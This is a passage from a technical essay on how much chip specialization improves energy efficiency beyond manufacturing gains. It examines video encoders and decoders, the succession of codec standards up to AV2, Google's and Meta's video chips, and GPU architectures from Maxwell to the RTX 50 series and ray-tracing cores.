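| Version | Energy saving over the original processors | Energy compared with the ASIC |
|---|---|---|
| Original processors | 1× | 500× |
| With general-purpose parallelism and fused instructions | 10× | 50× |
| With custom operations and storage | 160–170× | 3× |

Custom operations therefore saved a further factor of 16 or 17, more than general-purpose parallelism did. In the original paper, Hameed and colleagues put the gain from custom operations at 25 and the gain from general-purpose parallelism at 7, which multiply to nearly the same total. The two gains overlap because the custom operations also work in parallel. But that extra parallelism depended on the custom storage, because ordinary vector registers couldn't have supplied 256 pairs of pixels per cycle.

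Entropy coding gained the least. It is a serial task, so vector instructions don't help it, and the first stage made it only 1.1 times as fast, with almost no energy saving. It used 1.7% of the encoder's energy at the start, but if that amount hadn't fallen, the encoder's total energy use could never have dropped more than 59-fold. The group rewrote the algorithm and added instructions for its branching steps, which cut the energy used for entropy coding by a factor of 8. By these figures, entropy coding still accounts for over a third of the energy the final design uses.

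The factor of 500 is dated. The processors and the ASIC represent 90 nm technology, and the Pentium 4 had much narrower vector units than current CPUs. But its cause, the overhead of each instruction, still applies.

### Twelve decoder chips, 2006 to 2017

The experiment measured the move to specialized hardware. Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied what happened afterwards by comparing twelve decoder chips described in engineering papers, made on processes from 180 to 28 nm.

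The fastest decoder, a 40 nm chip for 8K video, had 64 times the throughput of the first, a 180 nm chip from 2006. It had about 36 times as many transistors, so throughput per transistor rose 1.8 times. But transistors also switch faster at 40 nm than at 180 nm. With faster switching included in the model, the physical gain exceeds 64, so the specialization return is below 1. The most efficient chip, made at 28 nm, decoded 34 times as many pixels per joule as the first, and its specialization return was also below 1.

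On this evidence, all of the gain came from manufacturing, and design slightly reduced it. The overall size of manufacturing's contribution is believable, but several problems with the data make it hard to tell whether the return from design was slightly below 1 or slightly above it.

The next table gives the energy per pixel of nine chips, seven of them from the analysis. One nanojoule per pixel equals a billion pixels per joule. The figures up to 2013 come from a comparison by Tikekar's group. The 2016 figure comes from the title of that chip's paper, and the 2017 figure assumes the chip draws its highest reported power, 690 milliwatts, when decoding 8K video at 120 frames a second.

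| Published | Codec | Node | Voltage | Chip, nJ per pixel | DRAM, nJ per pixel | Among the twelve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | H.264 and older | 130 nm | 1.2 V | 1.13 | – | yes |
| 2009 | H.264 | 65 nm | 0.7 V | 0.07 | – | no |
| 2010 | H.264 | 90 nm | 1.0 V | 0.28 | – | yes |
| 2011 | H.264 | 90 nm | 1.0 V | 0.36 | 1.11 | yes |
| 2012 | H.264 | 65 nm | 1.2 V | 0.21 | 1.27 | yes |
| 2013 | HEVC | 90 nm | 1.0 V | 1.92 | – | no |
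| 2013 | HEVC draft | 40 nm | 0.9 V | 0.31 | 0.88 | yes |
| 2016 | VP9 and others | 28 nm | – | 0.19 | – | yes |
| 2017 | HEVC | 40 nm | – | 0.17 | – | yes |

### How far the twelve chips can be trusted

The most efficient chip in the table is the 65 nm decoder by Sze's group, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff left out. It used about a third as much energy per pixel as the 28 nm chip of 2016. Much of its advantage comes from low voltage. The 65 nm chip of 2012 used 3.2 times as much energy per pixel as Sze's chip, and since energy scales with the square of voltage, the difference between 1.2 and 0.7 volts should account for a factor of 2.9. Sze's chip also decoded a simpler form of H.264 at a much lower resolution. Still, if Fuchs and Wentzlaff had included it, efficiency in their data would have peaked in 2009.

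The choice of the first chip matters just as much, because starting in 2007 instead of 2006 turns a small design gain into a loss. The rough rule used earlier for mining chips, capacitance times voltage squared, gives a physical gain of about 26 from 180 to 28 nm at the usual voltages of 1.8 and 0.9 V. Dividing the 34-fold improvement since 2006 by that gain gives a return of 1.3. From the 130 nm chip of 2007, the same rule gives a physical gain of 8.3, but energy per pixel improved 5.9-fold by 2016, a return of 0.7.

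The chips also do different work. The first seven, up to 2012, belong to the H.264 generation, and the last five decode HEVC or VP9, which demand more computation per pixel. Pixels per joule doesn't account for that extra computation. One of the twelve can also encode, and several support a range of older codecs.

Most of the chips were research prototypes, although three came from engineers at MediaTek. A research chip can leave out parts that a product needs (the 2013 HEVC chip left out one of the filters), and its makers can measure it under favorable conditions.

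Transistor counts are also uncertain. Fuchs and Wentzlaff estimated them from the number of logic gates and memory bits, but some of the papers don't give the amount of on-chip memory. This is a serious gap because, at the usual four transistors per gate and six per bit, memory accounts for about two-thirds of the transistors in the 2013 HEVC chip and about a fifth in the 2007 chip.

Leaving out external memory causes the largest distortion. By Tikekar's figures, the 2012 chip and its DRAM together draw about 2.9 watts. Fuchs and Wentzlaff give 690 milliwatts as the highest power in their data, so they must have counted the chips alone. Between the 90 nm chip of 2011 and the 65 nm chip of 2012, the chip's own energy per pixel fell by about 40%, but the total including DRAM, which a phone's battery has to supply, stayed at just under 1.5 nanojoules.

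Leaving out the DRAM also hides the benefit of some of the best design work. The cache in the 2013 chip adds transistors and uses about a quarter of the chip's power, but doesn't increase the number of pixels decoded. It therefore lowers the chip's return, even though it saves about six times its own power in the DRAM. For this reason, and because of the harder codecs, the true return for decoders is probably higher than the published one, but we can't tell by how much from the published data.

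### Newer measurements

Between the last two HEVC chips at 40 nm, energy per pixel fell from 0.31 nanojoules in 2013 to about 0.17 in 2017, a factor of 1.8. A difference in voltage could explain part of that drop, but the later chip also decodes the final standard, including the filter that the earlier one lacked. As with mining chips, designers were still finding improvements on a manufacturing process they already knew.

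Other designers reduced the energy used by memory. *A fully integrated energy efficient H.265/HEVC decoder with eDRAM for wearable devices* reports that DRAM accesses in most decoders use 2.8 to 6 times as much energy as the processing. The chip it describes stores frames in on-chip DRAM, compresses them to half their size, and switches on memory banks only when needed. It draws 25 to 31 milliwatts in total for video 1,920 pixels wide. The 2013 chip and its external DRAM would use about 74 milliwatts for video of that width at 30 frames a second, judging by their energy per pixel. The comparison is approximate because it depends directly on frame rates. Measuring the decoder's energy without the memory's would not show this kind of saving.

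Commercial decoders are now small parts of larger chips, and their makers seldom publish energy per pixel, but researchers can measure their energy use from outside. Kränzler, Herglotz and Kaup did this in *A Comprehensive Review of Software and Hardware Energy Efficiency of Video Decoders* (2024). They played the same videos on the hardware decoder of a small ARM computer and in software on an Intel desktop processor, then subtracted each machine's idle power. The hardware used 4–9% as much energy as well-optimized software, an advantage of about 11 to 23 times, though part of that advantage comes from comparing two different machines.

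The hardware's advantage over the plain reference software, which didn't use vector instructions, was about 100-fold. Better software on the same processor closed most of that gap. The clearest case was AV1, a newer codec, for which optimized software with vector instructions reduced the hardware's advantage from about 98-fold to 11-fold.

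## How new video standards restart specialization

Every Bitcoin mining chip computes the same function as the first one, but the computation a video chip performs changes because engineers release a new standard every few years. Each new standard requires more computation per pixel so that video can be sent in fewer bits.

### Six standards since 2003

International standards committees wrote H.264 (2003), HEVC (2013) and VVC (2020), and device makers pay patent royalties to use them. Google released VP9 in 2013. The Alliance for Open Media (AOMedia), whose members include Google, Netflix, Amazon, Apple and Meta, followed it with AV1 (2018) and AV2 (2026), and its policy is to charge no royalties. All six formats predict each block of the picture and send a correction. The newer ones offer more ways to predict, so the correction can be smaller.

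Engineers compare two codecs by encoding the same videos with both at several bitrates and plotting quality against bitrate. The average gap between the curves gives the share of bits the newer codec saves at equal quality. Engineers usually measure quality as PSNR, which depends on the error in each pixel, or as VMAF, a score meant to match viewers' judgments.

| Standard | Compared with | Bits saved | Encoding work | Decoding work | Basis |
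|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.264 | MPEG-2 | 50% | – | 4× | estimate by Sze's group |
| HEVC | H.264 | 50% | – | – | design goal |
| VP9 | H.264 | about 40% | 4.6× | – | Google's tests |
| AV1 | HEVC | 20% | – | – | a developer's figure |
| VVC | HEVC | 30–50% | – | – | design goal |
| AV2 | AV1 | 30–34% | 33× | 3.9× | AOMedia members' tests |

The VP9 row comes from *Warehouse-Scale Video Acceleration* (Ranganathan, Stodolsky and colleagues, 2021), which describes Google's encoding chip. With VP9, the chip needed 30% fewer bits than standard H.264 software but 18% more than VP9 software. The VP9 software therefore needed roughly 0.59 times as many bits as the H.264 software (0.70 ÷ 1.18). The same server encoded 714 million pixels a second in H.264 and 154 million in VP9, which gives the factor of 4.6.

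AV2 has the most complete measurements. *Video Quality Evaluation Methodology and Result of AV2 Compression Performance* (Lei, Vibhoothi and colleagues, 2026) found that AV2 needs 29.8% fewer bits than AV1 for the same quality as measured by PSNR, and 33.8% fewer as measured by VMAF. The saving is about 40% for screen recordings and animation but only 15% for still images. AOMedia's *AV2* predicts that viewers will see a gain closer to 40%.

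The added work is harder to estimate because AV2's test software is slow. AV2's designers aimed for finished products to need at most 5 times AV1's encoding work and twice its decoding work. The test software takes 33 times as long as AV1 to encode and 3.86 times as long to decode. Faster settings already cut AV2's encoding time tenfold and lose at most 2% of the compression. That would reduce the factor of 33 to about 3.3, but AV1's encoder has faster settings too. Kempf, whose group is writing a fast AV2 decoder, estimates in *Let dav2d be* that decoding work increases roughly five times.

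Direct comparisons with VVC are less common. *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (2026) used HEVC, AV1, VVC and AV2 as baselines for still images, and AV2 was the strongest. Still images don't test prediction between frames, which provides much of a video codec's compression.

Meta's *MSVP* (2023), an article about the company's own video chip, gives a rule of thumb that each generation of video standards compresses about 50% better and takes ten times the computation. AV2's 30% improvement suggests that the 50% figure is now too high.

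### Counting work instead of pixels

The 28 nm VP9 decoder of 2016 processed 5.9 times as many pixels per joule as the 130 nm H.264 decoder of 2007. Dividing that by the physical gain of 8.3 gives a specialization return of 0.7, but decoding a pixel takes more work in VP9 than in H.264.

To correct for the harder codec, multiply the gain in pixels per joule by the extra work in each pixel:

return per unit of work = gain in pixels per joule × extra work per pixel ÷ physical gain

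The sources above give no decoding figure for VP9 against H.264, but the AV2 figures show how much one generation can add.

| Extra work per pixel | Origin of the figure | Gain per unit of work | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | no correction | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| 2× | AOMedia's target for AV2 over AV1 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| 3.86× | test software, AV2 over AV1 | 23 | 2.8 |

The return reaches 1 if VP9 takes just 1.4 times as much decoding work as H.264. The apparent decline in decoder design could therefore result entirely from counting pixels. The correction is imperfect because it relies on running time in software, which is a poor guide to work in hardware. A filter that takes a processor many instructions may need only a small circuit, while a new serial step may be hard to speed up in either software or hardware.

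Pixels per joule also leaves out the better compression that the extra decoding work makes possible. Suppose an AV2 decoder uses twice as much energy per pixel as an AV1 decoder made on the same process. It decodes half as many pixels per joule, but the viewer gets the same picture at 7 megabits a second instead of 10. The lower bitrate reduces network traffic and storage costs.

### Why an old decoder can't play a new standard

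A decoder has to reproduce the encoder's prediction exactly. If one filter rounds a value differently, the error enters the stored frame and spreads to every later frame predicted from it. A chip that has the right transform but the wrong filter therefore can't decode the video correctly on its own.

*AV2 video codec* (Norkin, 2026) lists what changed from AV1. Norkin, an Nvidia engineer, co-chaired the group that developed AV2. The group kept one of AV1's loop filters and nearly all of its method for adding film grain. It redesigned two other filters, added two new ones and dropped a tool for enlarging frames. The largest block is now 256 by 256 pixels, four times the area of AV1's largest, so a decoder may need bigger buffers.

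AV2 can also use trellis-coded quantization, in which the value of each transmitted number depends on a state set by the numbers before it. AV1 has no such dependence, so a circuit could scale many of these numbers at once. Hardware engineers from the main decoder makers reviewed the tools proposed for AV2, and the group developing the standard arranged the loop filters so that some can run in parallel.

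Designers can build on existing decoders when a new standard arrives. In June 2026, VeriSilicon, which sells circuit designs to chip makers, announced AV2 support for an existing decoder. According to VeriSilicon's *芯原推動AV2在下一代視訊與串流媒體應用中實現商業化佈局*, the design can also handle seven older formats, including H.264, HEVC, VVC, VP9 and AV1. Customers need the older formats because old videos remain in use. The circuits for the older formats take up area without speeding up AV2 decoding, which lowers a new chip's throughput per transistor and therefore its measured return.

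### The wait for hardware

Streaming Learning Center's *How Fast Will AV2 Deploy?* describes how long each standard took to reach televisions. Its author works in marketing for NETINT, which makes video encoding chips.

| Standard | Finished | Built into televisions |
|---|---|---|
| HEVC | January 2013 | some 2014 models |
| VP9 | 2013 | 2015 models |
| AV1 | March 2018 | some models from mid-2020 |
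| VVC | July 2020 | few by mid-2026, except in Brazil |
| AV2 | May 2026 | decoder designs on offer to chip makers since June 2026 |

How soon manufacturers add a decoder for a new standard depends more on demand than on circuit design. HEVC arrived just as manufacturers were starting to sell 4K televisions, and Netflix was streaming 4K in HEVC by April 2014. YouTube later offered 4K only in VP9, and then its most popular videos in AV1, so television makers had to support both. VVC had no comparable source of demand. Decoders can take longer to reach phones than televisions, and Apple took about five years to add one for AV1.

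Even after the first devices ship, most video services wait until perhaps 30% of their audience can play the new format, because they have to encode and store every video a second time. Streaming Learning Center estimates that the whole process takes four to six years when there is no urgency. AV1 has now completed it. Lemieux reports in *Reflections on 2025 and the Work Ahead* that by 2025 AV1 carried 30% of Netflix's streaming traffic and more than 70% of Meta's users watched video in it.

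Software decodes video in a new standard until hardware decoders are available. Developers at VideoLAN, the group behind the VLC media player, wrote an AV1 decoder called dav1d because they doubted that hardware would arrive soon enough. Some AOMedia members thought the effort unnecessary, though the alliance paid for part of it. Chrome, Firefox, Safari, Android and Windows now use dav1d. Much of its speed comes from hand-written vector code. Kempf had twice announced that the decoder was as fast as it could get on Intel-type processors before version 0.5.0 made it another 3–7% faster.

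AV2 is following the same path. VideoLAN's dav2d can already decode it, but most of the optimization remains to be done, and Kempf expects current machines to struggle until that work is done. *YouTube streams may look better and buffer less* (McNeal, 2026) reports that YouTube plans to introduce AV2 in early 2027, at first only on the web, where a browser update can deliver the decoder. *YouTube добавит поддержку AV2 в начале 2027 года, Intel готовит SVT-AV2* (OpenNET, 2026) adds that Google is testing Chrome with AV2 internally and that Intel is writing its own AV2 software.

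Good software also reduces a hardware decoder's advantage, as the AV1 measurements by Kränzler's group showed. When a standard is new, part of the hardware's large apparent advantage exists only because the software is immature.

### Encoding and the search for fewer bits

A video standard specifies how to decode a stream, so each stream has one correct output, but an encoder can produce any stream that decodes properly. It can usually find a shorter stream by trying more block sizes, motion vectors and reference frames, and its designers decide when the improvement is no longer worth the energy.

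Meta (2026) tried an open-source AV1 encoder in video calls on a Pixel 8 and found the phone used 14% more power than with H.264. The company switched to a simpler AV1 encoder of its own, which uses about as much power as H.264.

A video service has reason to search longer, because it encodes a video once and may send it millions of times. It also has to produce many versions of each video. YouTube takes in hundreds of hours of video every minute and converts each upload into a range of resolutions and formats. Google did this conversion on ordinary servers until it built the video coding unit (VCU).

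Each VCU has ten encoder cores and three decoder cores. One encoder core can encode 4K video at 60 frames a second in H.264 or VP9. Memory bandwidth was the tightest limit on the design, so each encoder core keeps a window of 768 by 192 pixels from earlier frames on the chip. For VP9, this means the core fetches any pixel at most twice per frame. Lossless compression of the stored frames halves the traffic for reading them. Because the window is on the chip, the core can search all of it, a larger area than encoding software usually searches.

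Ranganathan and colleagues compared the VCU with a server containing two Intel Skylake processors, and with the same server plus four Nvidia T4 graphics cards. Each system encoded 15 public test videos. The last two columns give throughput per dollar relative to the plain server, counting the purchase price and three years of running costs.

| System | H.264, million pixels/s | VP9, million pixels/s | H.264 per dollar | VP9 per dollar |
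|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Skylake CPUs | 714 | 154 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| With four T4 GPUs | 2,484 | – | 1.5 | – |
| With 8 VCUs | 5,973 | 6,122 | 4.4 | 20.8 |
| With 20 VCUs | 14,932 | 15,306 | 7.0 | 33.3 |

Google's headline claim of a 20- to 33-fold improvement is true only of VP9. For H.264, the gain was 4.4- to 7-fold. The gap in energy efficiency is even wider. Video output per watt rose 6.7-fold for H.264 and 68.9-fold for VP9, although the VP9 figure is for producing several resolutions at once.

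These measurements are an example of the work-per-pixel problem. The VCU processes almost the same number of pixels per second in H.264 and VP9, but the CPUs take 4.6 times as long per pixel in VP9 as in H.264. Measured by the CPU time it replaces, the same chip therefore does about 4.8 times as much work on VP9 as on H.264. One VCU matches the throughput of one two-processor server in H.264 and five in VP9.

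The comparison overstates the VCU's advantage in one respect, because at equal quality the chip initially produced 11.5% more bits than H.264 software and 18% more than VP9 software. It needed the extra bits because its pipeline couldn't use every technique available to a CPU. Google then improved the host server software that decides how many bits each frame gets. Within 16 months, the VCU's bitrates in production had fallen below those of the software encoders, without any change to the chip.

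The VCU also let Google encode every upload straight away in both H.264 and the better codec, VP9. Encoding five seconds of 4K video in VP9 had often taken 15 minutes on several CPU cores, so Google had made VP9 versions only of its most popular videos, some time after upload.

Google was already installing a second-generation VCU with AV1 support in 2021, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google’s New Custom Data Center Chip Improves YouTube Videos*. Google's engineers had written the encoder core in C++ and used a compiler to turn it into a circuit, which took a fifth to a tenth as much code as the usual method. Google's slides for the Hot Chips conference describe moving such a design to a new manufacturing process as trivial. These advantages reduce the work of starting again with each standard.

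Meta's chip, the Meta Scalable Video Processor (MSVP), does similar work for Facebook and Instagram using about 10 watts. Meta reported in 2023 that the chip was about 9 times as fast as software at encoding H.264 and 50 times as fast at encoding VP9. Meta doesn't say what processor ran the software, so these ratios aren't directly comparable with Google's. But for both companies, the speedup was roughly five times as large for VP9 as for H.264.

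To choose between two ways of coding a block, an encoder needs to know how many bits each would take. Entropy coding is serial, so the exact count depends on the blocks already coded. MSVP estimates the count instead, which lets it evaluate many options in parallel. In H.264, it compressed better than a slow, high-quality setting of the standard software.

Meta left AV1 encoding to the next generation of its video chip, the MSVP, and accounts of that generation conflict. SemiAnalysis says a second-generation MSVP made AV1 widespread in Instagram's short videos, but a Meta engineer quoted in Streaming Media's *How Meta Transcodes Video in the Cloud* mentions only H.264 and VP9.

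### Renewed gains or a hidden plateau

The data-centre encoders seem to show that a new video standard makes further gains from specialization possible. Their advantage over CPUs was larger for more computationally demanding codecs. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument that design gains run out assumes a fixed computation, but video encoding changes with each new standard.

But Google and Meta were replacing software on CPUs, so most of the jump came from a platform change. Consumer devices had made the same change years earlier, and H.264 encoding ASICs already existed when Hameed's group used one as its target in 2010. The VCU shows that a mature field can still contain a large market that hasn't moved to specialized hardware, but it doesn't show that new video ASICs improve much on earlier ones.

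A new standard can also hide a plateau in decoder design. AV1 was finished in 2018, the year TSMC's 7 nm process entered volume production, and AV2 came out a few months after 2 nm did. By TSMC's stated power savings, work per joule rose by a factor of 2.7 to 3.1 between those processes. If AV2 meets its target of twice AV1's decoding work, a 2 nm chip could decode a pixel of AV2 for 65–74% of the energy that a 7 nm chip needs for a pixel of AV1, even if its decoder design were no more efficient than the old one. Viewers would still get longer battery life and use 30% less data. If decoding work instead rose 3.86-fold, as it did in the test software, the energy per pixel would rise by 25–43% unless better design made up the difference.

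Comparing chips for the same standard avoids this confusion, but few such pairs exist. The 1.8-fold gain between the two 40 nm HEVC decoders is similar to the gain in Bitcoin miners within a single process, where the task never changed. This thin evidence suggests that a new standard creates new work for decoder designers but doesn't lead to larger gains than they would have made without it.

The case for renewed gains is stronger for encoders than for decoders, because encoder designers can use extra computation to save bits as well as energy, even under a single standard. The savings in bits also have limits. Lei and colleagues tracked AV2's compression from 2021 to 2025 and found that it improved steadily at first, then levelled off as the standard matured.

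## Graphics chips between fixed and programmable hardware

Graphics chips had to be more flexible than miners or decoders because every new game can light and color its scenes in its own way, while video standards change only every few years. Graphics chips started out almost entirely fixed, became largely programmable in the 2000s, and have gained new fixed-function units since 2018.

### From triangles to pixels

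A game describes its world as triangles. For every frame, the GPU turns them into an image through a series of steps called the rendering pipeline:

1. Vertex processing calculates where each corner (vertex) of a triangle falls on the screen.
2. Rasterization finds the pixels that the triangle covers and creates a "fragment" for each one, with its position and its distance from the camera.
3. Fragment processing calculates the fragment's color from the lighting and the material. It usually looks up a texture, which is an image stretched over the surface, and blends the stored values nearest to the point it needs. This blending is texture filtering.
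4. Pixel operations discard fragments that lie behind something already drawn and blend the rest into the image.

*NVIDIA Tesla* (Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues, 2008) describes how some of these steps became programmable. Nvidia's GeForce 256 of 1999 had fixed circuits for vertices and fragments. In 2001, the GeForce 3 let game developers write short programs, called shaders, for vertices. The Radeon 9700 extended this to fragments in 2002.

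Earlier graphics chips had separate processors for vertices and fragments, typically about three fragment processors for every vertex processor. Few scenes matched that ratio. Large triangles left the vertex processors mostly idle, and small ones left the fragment processors mostly idle. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 of 2006 replaced both kinds with 128 identical cores that could run any shader. Giving up this specialization could make a chip faster because more of its circuits had work to do.

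Nvidia's GPUs group threads, each handling one vertex or fragment, into "warps" of 32 that share every instruction and its overhead. But when threads in a warp need to take different branches, the chip runs each branch in turn while the other threads wait.

Rasterization, texture filtering and pixel operations stayed in fixed hardware. In *High-Performance Software Rasterization on GPUs*, Laine and Karras (2011) replaced the pipeline from triangle setup onwards with software running on the shader cores of an Nvidia GTX 480. Across five scenes and three resolutions, the software took 1.5 to 8 times as long as the same card's fixed hardware. The scenes used very simple shading. In a real game, shading takes most of the time and runs on the same cores either way, so the slowdown for a whole frame might be smaller. But the software has to share those cores with shading, while the fixed units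 can work at the same time.

Most of the benefit came from handling data rather than arithmetic. Laine and Karras estimated that a circuit for finding which pixels a triangle covers would speed up their software by only 3–7%, while access to the chip's existing pixel-operation units would speed it up by up to 80%.

The case for fixed hardware is stronger for texture filtering. Intel designed its Larrabee graphics chip to rasterize in software but kept a fixed texture unit. In slides for the Hot Chips conference, Intel estimated that software would take 12 times as long to filter textures, and 40 times as long if it also had to decompress them.

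These ratios measure time, so they aren't directly comparable with the 500-fold energy gap that Hameed's group found between processors and a video-encoding ASIC. Still, they suggest that a fixed unit gains less over a GPU's shader cores than over a CPU, because shader cores already avoid some of the CPU's waste.

### Frame rates from 2011 to 2017

A game run at the same settings on every card is a nearly fixed task, so frame rate is a better measure for graphics chips than pixels per second was for video decoders. Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared published results for 24 games with their model of each GPU's physical potential. They show five tests in detail, each run on more than 20 GPUs. The tests use three games at different settings. The table gives the gains over about six years, from curves fitted to the results. FHD is 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and QHD is 2,560 × 1,440.

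| Test | Gain in frames per second | Return | Gain in frames per joule | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crysis 3, FHD | 4.15 | 0.95 | 4.71 | 1.27 |
| Battlefield 4, FHD | 4.59 | 1.16 | 5.24 | 0.99 |
| Battlefield 4, QHD | 5.05 | 1.14 | 5.63 | 1.22 |
| GTA V, FHD | 5.07 | 1.27 | 6.03 | 1.20 |
| GTA V, FHD, slowest 1% of frames | 5.91 | 1.44 | 7.50 | 1.47 |

The median of the ten returns is 1.2, or about 3% a year. That is close to the 4–5% a year for Bitcoin miners since 2016. In both cases, most of the improvement came from manufacturing.

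The returns are given to two decimal places but are less precise than that. Dividing each gain by its return gives the model's physical gain, which should depend only on the chips. For frames per joule, it ranges from 3.7 to 5.3, probably because of the choice of cards in each test and the curve fitting. With that much variation, a return of 1.2 is hard to distinguish from a return of 1, which would mean no gain beyond the physical one.

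Frame rates can also understate how much a GPU has improved, because the CPU has to prepare every frame. When the CPU can't keep up, a faster graphics card barely raises the frame rate. This may be why Battlefield 4 gained more at the higher resolution, which gives the GPU more work per frame but adds little for the CPU.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff also compared whole architectures, the design families that GPU makers replace every few years. When two architectures had at least five games in common, they averaged the results across those games. They compared other pairs indirectly, through intermediate architectures. From Nvidia's Tesla at 65 nm to its Pascal at 16 nm, gains reached 13- to 16-fold, while returns were only 1.0 to 1.6. Pascal's return was about the same as that of Tesla, which was built four nodes earlier.

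### Why the first design on a new node scores badly

In these data, the return dips with the first architecture on each new node, such as Nvidia's Fermi at 40 nm.

Such a dip is likely because of how the return is calculated. Suppose a new node doubles a chip's physical potential, and the first design to use it renders 1.7 times as many frames as its predecessor. The return falls to 0.85 (1.7 divided by 2), even though the new chip is much faster. If a second design on that node renders 25% more frames than the first with the same number of transistors, the return rises to 1.06.

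A new manufacturing process brings its physical gain all at once, but designers need time to use it. They have to keep more cores supplied with work, and developers have to adapt compilers and games to the new chip. The process itself also takes time to mature.

The pattern also affects the long comparison. Pascal was the only 16 nm architecture in the data, so the series ends with the kind of design that tends to score low. The series would have looked better if it had ended with Nvidia's Maxwell, the last 28 nm design.

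### Kepler to Maxwell at 28 nm

Maxwell took that form because manufacturing had stalled. By September 2014, TSMC's 28 nm process had been the best available for large GPUs for nearly three years, and its 20 nm process was ready only for phone chips. Smith (2014), in *The NVIDIA GeForce GTX 980 Review*, expected a fourth year at 28 nm and noted that GPU makers would have to rely on better designs.

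Nvidia's RTX 50 series allows a second same-node comparison because it uses the same TSMC 4N process, a version of 5 nm, as the RTX 40 series. The table shows both comparisons, with specifications and frame rates from Smith for the older pair and from KitGuru's *Nvidia RTX 5090 Review* (2025) for the newer pair. The last row divides the gain in frame rate by the change in rated power.

| | GTX 780 Ti (Kepler) to GTX 980 (Maxwell) | RTX 4090 to RTX 5090 |
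|---|---|---|
| Process | 28 nm | 4N |
| Shader cores | 2,880 → 2,048 | 16,384 → 21,760 |
| Boost clock | 928 → 1,216 MHz | 2,520 → 2,407 MHz |
| Rated power | 250 → 165 W | 450 → 575 W |
| Frame rate | about +10% | +22% at 1440p, +29% at 4K |
| Frames per joule at rated power | 1.67× | 0.95–1.01× |

The GTX 980 was slightly faster than the card it replaced and used about a third less power. It also had 5.2 billion transistors instead of 7.1 billion, so it rendered about 1.5 times as many frames per transistor. Gains of this size normally require a new manufacturing process.

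Measurements support the rated power figures. bit-tech's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 980 Review* measured 299 watts for a whole PC with the GTX 980, more than 80 watts below the same PC with a GTX 780 Ti. The cards' ratings differ by 85 watts. Sandhu (2014), in *Nvidia GeForce GTX 980 (28nm Maxwell)*, found that the PC with the older card used 35% more power, which implies that the PC with the GTX 980 produced 1.5 times as many frames per joule. AnandTech's *Short Bytes* (2014) reports a smaller power saving of 18%, which implies about 1.3 times as many frames per joule. Whole-PC figures understate the card's improvement because the rest of the computer draws power with either card.

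AnandTech's *Final Words* credits Maxwell with doubling Nvidia's performance per watt at 28 nm. The comparison with the GTX 780 Ti shows a smaller gain, but even the lower estimates are well above the median return of 1.2 over six years. However, the GTX 780 Ti used Nvidia's largest Kepler chip, which was also used for scientific computing, so some of its circuits may have done little for games.

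*Hidden Secrets* (Smith, 2016) lists the changes that produced the gain. Nvidia divided each cluster of cores into smaller partitions, which were easier to keep busy and wasted less power on the wires between them. It also enlarged the chip's main cache and refined the circuits at the transistor level.

Nvidia also changed how the chip rasterizes, but did not disclose it. David Kanter of the site Real World Tech discovered this in 2016 by observing the order in which the chip filled in triangles. Earlier Nvidia chips had drawn each triangle across the whole frame before starting the next. Maxwell divides the screen into tiles, as phone GPUs had done for years, and works on one tile at a time. A tile's pixels fit in on-chip memory, so the chip needs fewer accesses to external memory, which use far more energy.

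Maxwell is therefore evidence that graphics designers had not run out of improvements by 2014. But each of these changes supports the narrower claim that an improvement can be made only once. A chip that already works in tiles can't gain from adopting them again, and tiling had already worked in phone GPUs.

### RTX 40 to RTX 50

The newer comparison had very different results. KitGuru tested 12 games without ray tracing or generated frames and found the RTX 5090 22% faster than the RTX 4090 at 1440p and 29% faster at 4K. Gains in individual games at 4K ranged from 18% to 43%.

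A larger chip explains nearly all of that. The RTX 5090 has 33% more cores running at a 4% lower clock speed, so it can potentially do 27% more work in the same time. Frame rates rose by about that much, even though memory bandwidth rose 78%. In KitGuru's power measurements at 1440p, the RTX 5090 delivered slightly fewer frames per watt than the RTX 4090 and 8% fewer than the smaller RTX 4080 Super. Efficiency also fell from the previous generation at 1080p.

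The specialization return for this step is therefore about 1.0. By comparison, TechSpot reports that the RTX 4090, which did use a new process, was 60% faster than its predecessor at 4K. TechSpot argues that large gains on the same process would have required overhauling the architecture, which Nvidia didn't attempt.

A flat return doesn't prove that such an overhaul was impossible. Nvidia's main market for GPUs was games in 2014 and AI in 2025. The RTX 5090 supports a new 4-bit number format for AI and has more of the matrix units that run neural networks. Nvidia may have put less design effort into conventional rendering than it did for Maxwell and more into these AI features, which the frame rates in KitGuru's 12 games don't measure.

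### Ray-tracing units

Rasterization finds the pixels each triangle covers, while ray tracing follows a ray from the camera through each pixel until it hits a triangle. The program can then send more rays from that point, toward a light to check for shadows or in the mirror direction to find a reflection. Rasterization can only approximate shadows and reflections.

Testing every ray against millions of triangles would take too long, so the program first sorts the triangles into a tree of nested boxes. The search begins with the box around the whole scene. A ray that misses a box can't hit anything inside it, so the search skips the contents. If the ray hits the box, the search moves on to the smaller boxes inside and keeps a list of those it still has to check. When it reaches individual triangles, it tests them and records the nearest hit.

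Shader cores are bad at searching the tree because the 32 rays in a warp take different routes through it and need data from scattered places in memory. *Hash-Based Ray Path Prediction* (2019) reports that one GPU program spent more than 95% of its time on this search. At 95%, a circuit that made the search instantaneous would make the program 20 times as fast.

Nvidia added such a circuit, the RT core, to its Turing architecture. According to TechSpot, the first consumer card with one was the GeForce RTX 2080, released on 20 September 2018. The RT core tests rays against boxes and triangles in fixed hardware while the shader cores do other work. Nvidia says an RTX 2080 Ti traces about 10 billion rays a second, compared with 1.1 billion in software on the older GTX 1080 Ti, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s Turing Architecture Explored*.

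Independent tests found a smaller advantage. Sanzharov, Gorbonosov and colleagues compared the RT cores of an RTX 2070 with open-source software on the same card in *Examination of the Nvidia RTX*. In a small scene, the hardware was a little over twice as fast for rays leaving the camera, which travel in similar directions. It was four to five times as fast for rays scattered after a bounce, or in a scene of 224 million triangles. On a card without RT cores, the open-source software ran almost twice as fast as Nvidia's own software ray tracing. Much of the difference between their fivefold gain and Nvidia's tenfold one could therefore come from Nvidia's slower software baseline.

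The RT core is a platform change inside a programmable chip, so what happened afterwards is more important evidence for a plateau. *Accelerating Range Minimum Queries with Ray Tracing Cores* (2023) cites a further fourfold gain that Nvidia reports from Turing to Ada, the architecture of the RTX 40 series. Between the two, Nvidia moved from TSMC's 16 nm family to its 5 nm family, which has more than five times the stated logic density, so manufacturing could account for the whole gain.

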